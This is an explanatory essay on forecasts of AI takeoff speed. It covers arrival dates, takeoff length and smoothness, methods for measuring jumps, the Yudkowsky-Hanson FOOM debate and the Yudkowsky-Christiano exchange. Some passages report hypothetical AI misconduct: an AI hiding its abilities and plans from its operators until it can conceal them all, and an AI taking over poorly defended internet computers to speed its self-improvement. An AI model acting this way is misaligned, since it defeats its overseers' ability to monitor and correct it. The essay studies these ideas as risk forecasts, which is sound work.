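# Language models as faster and smoother than fast-takeoff views predicted

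## Arrival date, takeoff length and smoothness are three different predictions

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI at some ordinary level, such as that of a human professional, to AI far above it. Before 2020, some of the people most worried about AI expected a fast takeoff, lasting hours to months, with few weaker systems having any great effect beforehand to give warning. Language models then became broadly capable earlier than many of them had expected, but the models improved steadily as developers made them larger, each somewhat better than the last. AI has not so far made the leap that some of them forecast. Whether this record supports or undermines the fast-takeoff view depends on which prediction is being judged, because a forecast about AI usually contains at least three: when it arrives, how long the takeoff lasts and how smoothly progress runs.

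A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which enables it to answer questions, translate and write computer programs. Scaling means improving such models by increasing the number of adjustable values in the network (its parameters), the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 in its textbook as the standard example of progress that was large but roughly in line with the added scale and better training.

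The argument over takeoff goes back to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated it on a blog. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. Hanson, an economist, expected a change spread over decades. In the forum thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a member of MIRI's staff describes the institute's people as the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff. One of them is Nate Soares. A passage quoted in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* gives him as an example of someone who worries that gradual progress will at some point give way to a jump. Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, later became the leading defender of gradual change. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according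 to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Ajeya Cotra, whose *Biological Anchors* forecast estimates when AI will arrive from the computing power that training a human-level system might take, has argued with Yudkowsky about much the same questions.

### Three curves over ten years

An arrival date, or timeline, is the date by which a forecaster expects AI to reach a stated level. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Takeoff length is the time AI takes to get from one stated level to a much higher one, such as from AGI to superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Smoothness is how closely each new system follows the earlier trend on a stated measure.

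Forecasters disagree about when takeoff starts and what counts as a long one. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, slow if it lasts decades or centuries, and moderate if it falls in between. Tom Davidson, in a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, a starting point he acknowledged was fairly arbitrary, to when it could do 100%. He guessed that this would take about three years, and that going from AGI to superintelligence would then take one to twelve months.

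Suppose a scale on which AGI stands at 64 and superintelligence at 256, and three possible histories of the same ten years.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 45 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 91 | 65 |
| 8 | 256 | 128 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 258 |

All three curves reach AGI in year 6. Curve A doubles every year and reaches superintelligence in year 8, so its takeoff lasts two years. Curve B is just as smooth but doubles every two years, so its takeoff lasts four. Curve C has the same arrival date and takeoff length as A but is not smooth. It rises one point a year except in years 6 and 8, when it jumps. Moving curve A two years later would change only the arrival date. AGI would come in year 8 and superintelligence in year 10, with the same yearly doubling.

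The predictions are logically separate, but people's reasons for them often link them. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who used a two-by-two matrix to compare combinations of arrival date and takeoff speed. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought early arrival with slow takeoff was the safest combination. Part of his reasoning was that if AGI comes early, developers will have less spare computing power to add all at once, so takeoff is more likely to be slow. Other theories link the predictions differently. Someone who thinks every gain in AI is hard to win will expect AGI to arrive late and gradually. AGI would be expected soon and suddenly by someone who thinks explosive growth needs only modest ability. An early arrival is therefore evidence about takeoff only if one assumes a theory that connects the two.

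Smoothness does not determine takeoff length either. If superintelligence took three times the training computation of AGI, and developers tripled their training runs every year, AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in a year while progress stayed on trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes this kind of fast but continuous takeoff from a discontinuous one.

### Measuring a jump

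A jump is a single advance worth many months or years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns the idea into a sum. AI Impacts is a research group that went looking for abrupt advances in the history of technology, to help judge how likely they are in AI. Its researchers took the size of an advance, divided it by the yearly rate that had held before, and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

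*jump in years = (advance ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years elapsed*

In their worked example, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred or more large. For exponential growth, one counts doublings instead of units. If a quantity that has doubled every year grows eightfold in one year, it has made three years' progress in one, a jump of two years. A century's worth of progress made all at once is not a jump if it follows a century of stagnation, because it only makes up for lost time.

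The group collected 37 trends by looking for jumps, and found ten clear ones of more than a century of progress and five of between ten and a hundred years. Jumps do happen, but they were uncommon even where people expected to find them. A ten-year threshold is coarse for language models, which have been broadly useful for only a few years, so a jump of two years would matter a great deal.

A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress. A rise can make AI arrive much sooner than expected without a jump. Suppose AGI is 100 units away and progress runs at 2 units a year, so a forecaster expects it in fifty years. One jump of 20 units, followed by a return to the old rate, would bring the date forward by ten years. Doubling the rate would bring it forward by twenty-five years, and no single year would see more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

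A jump and a steeper trend are easy to confuse when data are sparse. If the rate triples from 2 to 6 units a year and nobody takes a reading for five years, the next reading shows an advance of 30 units. That is fifteen years' progress at the old rate, so it counts as a ten-year jump, though yearly readings would have shown a steeper line. AI Impacts used judgement to tell the two apart. It generally kept the old trend after one surprising point, and started a new, faster one after two in a row. The choice of trend can still decide the result. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the land speed records when it compared them with a single straight line, but it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it used several separate lines.

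### Which measure?

Drawing a trend line requires choosing what to measure. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin alone, from cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory to injuries among the workers. The group excluded measures that could be contrived to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one street after a household there finds the cheapest shop.

Four measures are often used for language models. Test loss is a model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that the model solves. Task length, or time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Revenue is what customers pay.

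The same history can look quite different when judged by arrival date, takeoff length or smoothness. For example, a model's chance of a mistake at each step of a job might halve every year (a rough stand-in for falling test loss), while a benchmark tests it on twenty-step jobs that require every step to be right.

| Year | Chance of a mistake per step | Score on twenty-step jobs | Steps completed half the time |
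|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% | 27.4 |

The error rate shows no sudden change in any year. Task length roughly doubles each year, which is also smooth on a log scale. But extrapolating in a straight line from the first two benchmark scores gives an expected gain of about one point in year 3, and the actual gain is eleven points, or nine or ten years' progress in one year. If customers will pay only for a model that finishes a twenty-step job more than half the time, revenue is zero for four years and then begins.

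Yudkowsky has long argued from this gap between measures. In a published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he grants that one can always find some step of a process that is continuous on some level, but denies that this makes the consequences continuous. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he thinks contained only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. Alexander illustrates the same idea with numbers. If an AI's effective IQ triples every year, the year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Christiano answers that developers put steady effort directly into making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise steadily, whatever happens on measures that nobody is trying to improve.

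That expectation is reasonable for usefulness in general, but weaker for any single use with a hard threshold, like the twenty-step job above. It also lets a forecaster who didn't choose a measure in advance find either smoothness or a jump in the record afterwards.

### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

In Christiano's "slow takeoff", AI transforms the economy before the most powerful systems exist. His test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would change the world faster than anyone alive has seen. A takeoff lasting a few years would also be too short to count as slow under Bostrom's definition.

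This is why Christiano said that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact from AI, sooner. He is right if the arrival date is held fixed, as it is in curves A and B. Both reach AGI in the same year, and B, which has the longer takeoff, is ahead until then. In year 2, B is at 16 and A is at 4. Yudkowsky, in his exchange with Christiano, called the phrasing disingenuous. He objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come further in the future, and that the two camps don't share a fixed date for when superintelligence comes within reach. His objection amounts to shifting curve B later. If B is delayed by four years, it leads A only until year 2, when both are at 4. By year 6, B has reached 16 and A has reached AGI. Christiano's "sooner" relies on a shared arrival date, but he and Yudkowsky expected different ones.

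*Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* claims that, for any given difficulty of AGI, a gradual takeoff implies an earlier arrival date. People who disagree about the difficulty can expect a sudden takeoff next week or a gradual one after 2150 without contradicting this claim. The post recommends the terms "gradual" and "sudden" instead of "slow" and "fast", so that nobody mistakes a claim about takeoff for one about timelines.

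Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, long misread "slow takeoff" as a takeoff that takes more calendar time. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff could well be quicker than a sharp one, because the AI available at each stage helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", mainly out of worry that policymakers may hear "slow" and conclude that AGI is a long way off.

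"Slow" is defensible if it describes the steepness of the curve, because B is less steep than A. The proposed replacements also leave out how long the takeoff lasts. A takeoff driven wholly by scaling could follow its trend line and still last less than a year, and its length matters more than its shape to anyone who has to pass a law or test a safety method during it.

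## 2008 to 2017: what the fast-takeoff view predicted

In December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to make a fast, local gain in capability at some point, which he called FOOM. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and by "local" he meant that one project would make the gain, not the rest of the economy. He thought the AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once the AI had such machinery, according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an essay critical of his forecasting record.

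Ten days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than weeks. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he considered that whole range a narrow window. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

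Yudkowsky (2013) gave a still wider range in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, allowing that an AI might take "months or years, or days or seconds" to get from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence. He was also very uncertain what signs of competence it would show in the meantime. These views rule out little except a takeoff of many decades.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast, the categories that most people have used since. A slow takeoff would give governments time to adapt, while a fast one would be over within days and leave people almost no time to deliberate. Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM is only a moderate takeoff on this scale. Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human level, and he thought a slow takeoff less likely than a moderate or fast one. He argued that speed depends on how much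 effort goes into improving the AI and how hard it is to improve. If the AI adds its own effort and the work gets no harder, improvement accelerates.

### An AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the design of AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the idea. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total return grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount accumulated, dy/dt = my, so the total compounds, y = e^(mt). People have used their knowledge to gain more knowledge, but they have not been able to redesign their brains with it. An AI that found a better way to store memories could install it in itself and start on the next problem with a better memory.

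Yudkowsky claimed that self-improvement should either stall or explode, because anything in between would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, stalls after optimising itself once for a gain of perhaps 50%. EURISKO, an early AI program that could alter its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving.

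In 2013 he illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, the neutron level rose and settled again at each step. At k = 1.0006 it stopped settling and doubled every two minutes. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. The rise was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

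If AI has a threshold like this, people make nearly all the improvements before the leap, at the speed of human research, so the trend from those years is a poor guide to what follows. The theory predicts roughly how capable an AI must be to reach the threshold, but not when that will happen. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the real explosion once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, though a cascade might begin earlier. In 2013, his median guess for the threshold was somewhere between an improved compiler and a sped-up version of the mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems in parallel. He wrote that if that von Neumann could not build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

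The claim that growth must stall or explode is weaker than it looks. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that m can take any value in dy/dt = my, so the equation has no dividing line between slow and fast growth. A sharp divide appears only if growth depends on some other power of y, as in dy/dt = m·y^a. Then y reaches infinity in finite time if a is above 1, and its percentage growth rate falls over time if a is below 1. But if a is close to 1, the difference is modest over any limited range. The table starts with growth of 10% a year.

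| Improvement | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 15 years | 14 years | 13 years |
| Thousandfold | 100 years | 69 years | 50 years |

A takeoff of weeks therefore requires a very large m, or an a well above 1. Yudkowsky also argued for extreme speed on the grounds that the range of possible speeds is so enormous that it would be a coincidence if AI improved at a pace people find comfortable. Another commenter answered that AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people will do all the early work, possibly for many years, and the AI will then still rely on the human economy for parts. That is a good reason to expect the early stages to be slow, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress once AI can do the research itself.

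### One insight and one team

Yudkowsky also thought that AI might be missing a few ideas. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. His example of such an insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that lets a program reason about probabilities. On this view, a project makes little progress until it finds the right insights, and then it may quickly build a general AI.

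In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario. In his scenario, a programming team much like those of the day would combine published insights with some deep ones of its own, work in its basement for a while and create an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* treats this as a forecast that AI would have very little effect on the world until a small team with little computing power took it over. By 2013 he was less specific about who would build the AI, and listed a hedge fund, academia, Google or a government.

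If a single insight causes the leap, no large AI industry will have grown steadily beforehand by selling useful products. The date is uncertain, because nobody can predict when an insight will come. Yudkowsky reasoned in 2013 that researchers were always trying new combinations of clever algorithms and brute-force search, and none had yet set off an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the next one probably wouldn't either, but that the chance that one would at some point in the coming decades was much higher.

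Hanson objected mainly to the "local" part. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his story of UberTool, an imaginary company that uses each of its tools to improve the others and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

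Hanson then listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, including designs that depend on a few crucial choices and earlier wins that make later wins easier. Leaked information and shared standards keep the lead smaller, because rivals can copy the leader. He thought information had leaked much more in the farming and industrial revolutions than at the origin of life, which was why the early leaders in those revolutions had won by less.

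Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work, and that Engelbart's team had too little of this feedback. In 2013 he noted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared algorithms. He wrote that Hanson's argument had shifted him significantly towards thinking that a takeoff spread across many AIs was not completely unthinkable, though he still leaned towards a local one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in an overview of the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky recommended, declined to assume that early AIs would be in one place.

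Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, from November 2008, describes the takeoff he thought most likely, in which the first human-level AIs are emulations, detailed scans of human brains running on computers. He had earlier predicted that world output in an economy of such machines would take between a month and a year to double. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would share in the growth than about whether it would be extraordinary. Hanson has so far been wrong about the route, since language models came first and nobody has yet run a human brain on a computer. He did better in stressing computing power and data, which he called "content", over architecture.

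### Unused computing power and neural networks

Another reason to expect a leap was that computers might already be powerful enough for AI, with nobody knowing how to use them. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents capacity legally. If ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and each improvement along the way shortens that further. Processors at the time also ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so an AI with the right algorithm might think much faster than people from the start.

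This theory implies that in the years before the leap, adding hardware to existing AI achieves little. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. The theory does not give an arrival date, but it implies that the later the right algorithm appears, the more unused computing power is available to it and the larger the jump. Altman's case for early arrival relies on the same link. If developers are already spending all they can on computing power and using it well, much less unused power is left for a sudden jump.

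A commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* recalled Yudkowsky telling people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence that, even if they succeeded, they would not be able to predict how it turned out. This is a reason not to want such an AI, rather than a forecast that neural networks would fail. In the post itself, Yudkowsky assumed that by default researchers with "shallow insights" would set off FOOM.

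The 2013 paper comes closer still to what later happened. Its possible triggers for an intelligence explosion include someone with money applying an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale". People did spend such sums on language models, but Yudkowsky was describing the start of a self-improvement cascade, and the spending was followed by years of larger models and growing sales. He had also expected a well-designed mind to learn from less data than a human needs. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, although he could fairly reply that they are not well-designed minds.

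A commenter called luzr described the technology better under *Hard Takeoff*, predicting that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would be a vast number of learned connections. The AI might find these as hard to reorganise as people find their own brains, so rewriting itself would gain it little. But luzr granted that it could still build a better successor, which would be enough for a hard takeoff.

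### From chimpanzee to Einstein

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a leap that had already happened. He noted that people share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and that human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry. He thought this suggested that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

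He called it only a light suggestion. The two lines separated long enough ago for many complex changes to occur, so the human lead might be the sum of a long cascade of them. The comparison might also not apply to AI that programmers build. He was more confident of a different lesson from the fossils, that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve on the way to human level. If it did, evolution should have taken ten times as long over each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors, but it did not.

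If AI follows this pattern, the systems just before the leap would have most of the machinery of general intelligence but would have achieved almost nothing with it. Going from chimpanzee level to human level would then take much less time than reaching chimpanzee level did, though the comparison is no basis for estimating how long.

The best-known picture of this idea is the scale in *My Childhood Role Model*, from May 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He drew a longer line, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and a lot of empty space to the right. He put the two humans close together because, he argued, they have the same brain parts with minor adjustments, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen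 the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

The scale measures distance between brain designs. It gives no time for AI to cross the human range, although many readers took it as a forecast that AI would do so very quickly, and people were still arguing in 2025 about whether it was one. Getting a time from the diagram requires adding a speed. Yudkowsky partly did so in a 2013 footnote, which described AI as moving at a slow but steady pace along a scale that runs from a rock, through bacterium, spider, lizard and mouse, to chimpanzee and human. Suppose that AI covers one unit a year, that ten units separate the chimpanzee from the village idiot, and that half a unit separates the village idiot from Einstein. AI would then take ten years to cross the first gap and six months to cross the second. But two designs can be close together and still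 differ greatly in how hard they are to build, and in that case one can infer little about time from the diagram.

### What they said about dates

Yudkowsky did give dates in his early writing. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a critique, quotes his guess in 1999, at about twenty, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and the critique describes these examples as "cherry-picked".

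Yudkowsky was later much more cautious about predicting dates. During the 2008 debate he told a commenter that he was not giving a timeframe, and in 2013 he used the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported surveys of experts with a combined median of 2040 for human-level machine intelligence. He thought the experts gave too little weight to much later dates.

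Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people might not see AGI coming. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable for everyone to leave the building at once, and he thought no event would do the same for AGI. As an example, he said that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that people can't infer that AGI is far off just because it looks hard with present tools, but he did not conclude that it was near.

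Yudkowsky came closest to giving a date in these years when he made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, also in 2017. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. Doubling a sum over thirteen years amounts to about 5.5% a year after inflation, so someone willing to borrow at that rate could take his side of the bet without expecting doom at all. If interest is ignored, he would expect to profit only if he put the chance of doom above 50%.

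### What later readers could check

The village idiot scale has no unit or speed, and the "last gear" has no measure of its size, so neither can settle much. Other forecasts from these years include a date, a duration or an order of events:

- Yudkowsky's team builds an AI that surpasses people between 2005 and 2020. This failed.
- Takeoff lasts weeks or hours, or perhaps two years (Yudkowsky, 2008). He started the clock no later than when an AI can write its own textbooks on AI theory.
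- Capability leaps at about the time AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers (Yudkowsky, 2008).
- A small team builds the first AGI with a few deep insights (Yudkowsky, 2011). His wider list of possible builders in 2013 makes this harder to hold him to.
- One project gets far ahead of everyone else (Yudkowsky). Hanson expected shared standards and leaked information to keep competitors closer together.
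- Emulated human brains are the first human-level AIs, and world output comes to double every month to every year (Hanson).
- AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in years at most, and probably not over decades (Bostrom, 2014).
- AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky took this side of the bet with Caplan.

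## 2018 to 2021: the rival forecasts made before ChatGPT

People who forecast a fast takeoff had said little about what the economy would look like in the years before AGI, except that AI would probably not have changed it much. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano made those years the test of his own view by forecasting that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a second version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

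World output now grows by roughly 3% a year. It would have to grow by 9% a year to double in eight years, 19% to double in four, and 100% to double in one. Christiano's forecast requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts, because any four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling. If growth runs at 15%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years and then reaches 100%, output rises 2.7-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, and his forecast is correct. If growth in those four years is instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 10%, output rises by only 28% and his forecast is wrong.

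He starts from the premise that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly capable one. He thought the slightly worse AI would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so the world would already have changed enormously by the time the best system existed. Investors would also have a reason to fund the slightly worse AI. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that only transformed the world, and to collect the profits in between.

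Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, and expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI before AI that is great at it. In 2021 he described a simple model in which AI systems replace human researchers. AI's output doubles in a year while people do the research, then in six months once AI takes over the research, then in three, and so on. Since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12, output could double any number of times within a year of that handover, unless something else held it back. Christiano's "slow takeoff" can therefore end very quickly. He thought it coherent, though unlikely, that all this could happen before AI had much effect on the physical economy.

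### Growth on trend until the end

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and then he and Christiano argued about it for several days in a chat room, with Cotra and others joining in. Christiano had described the fast-takeoff view as the belief that growth would leap from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view and that he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone died in a matter of seconds.

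A four-year doubling would therefore count heavily against Yudkowsky in advance, but ordinary growth would not prove him right until the world ended. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was predicting "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", and said he couldn't tell what this ruled out.

Yudkowsky mainly objected that Christiano had confused similar technology with similar effects. An earlier system might have 95% of a later one's technology but less than 10% of its impact. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

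Christiano thought such examples left out how small new inventions are when they start. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first to fly, but engineers had to make aeroplanes much better before anyone could run an airline. Cotra explained the disagreement as one about which event in AI corresponds to that first flight. For Christiano it had already happened, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that beat its rivals at recognising images, and AI was now in the long period of investment that follows. For Yudkowsky it would be AGI itself. AlexNet is the better match if AGI turns out to be a larger and more polished version of existing neural networks. If AGI needs a new idea, the years since AlexNet show little about what will happen once somebody has it.

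The atomic bomb was Yudkowsky's strongest example, and Christiano admitted it came closer to a sudden leap than almost any other technology. But he noted it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that was already spending more on weapons than any other. He also thought the first bombs were not wildly better than conventional ones for the money, though they would have been a significant improvement after a few more years and a few tens of billions more.

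Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect output to stay on trend. Governments and companies are slow to adopt new technology, and he thought this limited growth more than any shortage of cleverness did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and destroy the world with that technology before regulators approved the car. An AI might also hide what it can do. If it expected to conceal only 95% of its plans from its operators, it would wait to act until it could conceal all of them, so a small gain in ability would produce a large change in behaviour.

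He therefore thought that, as with Fermi's reactor, continuous progress in the technology gave little protection against shocks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were not preceded a year earlier by an attack a tenth the size that received a tenth of the news coverage.

Christiano and Cotra answered that houses and medicine were the wrong industries to look at, because they expected AI to go first into computer hardware, software, factories, solar panels and shipping, where regulators and the public have less say. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build these. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that regulation would keep growth near 5%, because AI companies can buy a lot of chips and electricity without waiting for regulators to approve self-driving cars. It doesn't settle whether growth will reach 19% a year for four years, which requires far more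 than a boom in one sector.

### Is there a secret left to find?

Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's forecast required investors to fund the approach that leads to AGI. If one project can spend a billion dollars on that approach before anybody else has spent a hundred million, weaker versions will not have had time to spread through the economy. He thought technology usually advances this way. Large sums went into transport before 1903, but very little went into anything like the Wright brothers' workshop. In his view, trillions of dollars might go into AI research while the system that ends the world comes from a small project pursuing a different approach.

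Carl Shulman, another participant, thought this required a huge algorithmic discovery to arrive at exactly the time when AI began to improve its own hardware and software. He accepted that AI would speed up wildly at that point, but discoveries of that size are very rare in computer science. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether the history of technology was of much use here. He said that whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about the world, and does not depend on how steadily people have built longer bridges. Cotra replied that the historical record is evidence on the narrower question of how often somebody finds one clever idea that greatly improves a thing many people are already working hard to improve.

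Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about why people are so much more capable than chimpanzees. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make a descendant far better at both. Developers do try to make AI useful, he reasoned, so they would not miss such an easy improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because management had neglected something obvious.

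Yudkowsky accepted that AI's development might look different because people were trying to make it general, but he still thought human evolution showed that a modest change in design can add many abilities at once. Christiano guessed that the change was mostly a larger brain. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, large dinosaurs or elephants had not become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would be a relatively smaller burden for them. He thought hominids must have had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue worth having. But when Cotra asked whether the important algorithms had appeared between chimpanzees and people, he said his view didn't require that. His answer weakens the comparison as evidence for a late leap, because if the good algorithms came tens of millions of years earlier, most of what followed could have been scaling.

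### The AI that comes two years earlier

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's estimates for the final stage overlapped. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from below human level to above it in two hours during a self-improvement cascade, or in a couple of years if progress went more like AlphaGo's. Christiano thought two years likely and ruled out two hours, because an AI that needs two years to take off should exist well before one that needs two hours, and so finish first.

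Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years for takeoff would come before one needing two hours, but he doubted that it would come more than two years earlier. Christiano's natural guess was that the time an AI needs for takeoff halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so at that rate the slower AI would arrive about thirteen years earlier and finish its takeoff about eleven years before the faster one arrived. For the two-hour AI to finish first, the takeoff time would have to halve about every eight weeks.

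Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would set off an intelligence explosion even if it ran for a billion times longer than the AI of thirty years later. On this view, the time an AI needs to set one off is in effect infinite until it reaches some level of ability, when the time becomes finite. Cotra suggested that the disagreement was mainly about how long that first finite time would be. Yudkowsky expected it to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main point. In 2021 neither of them could plot how the time would change, because no existing AI had a finite time to plot.

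### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo?

They did have data on Go, and Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo as a case that had surprised people who expected smooth progress. AlphaGo beat a European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. DeepMind followed it with stronger versions that learned entirely by playing against themselves, which Christiano referred to as AlphaZero.

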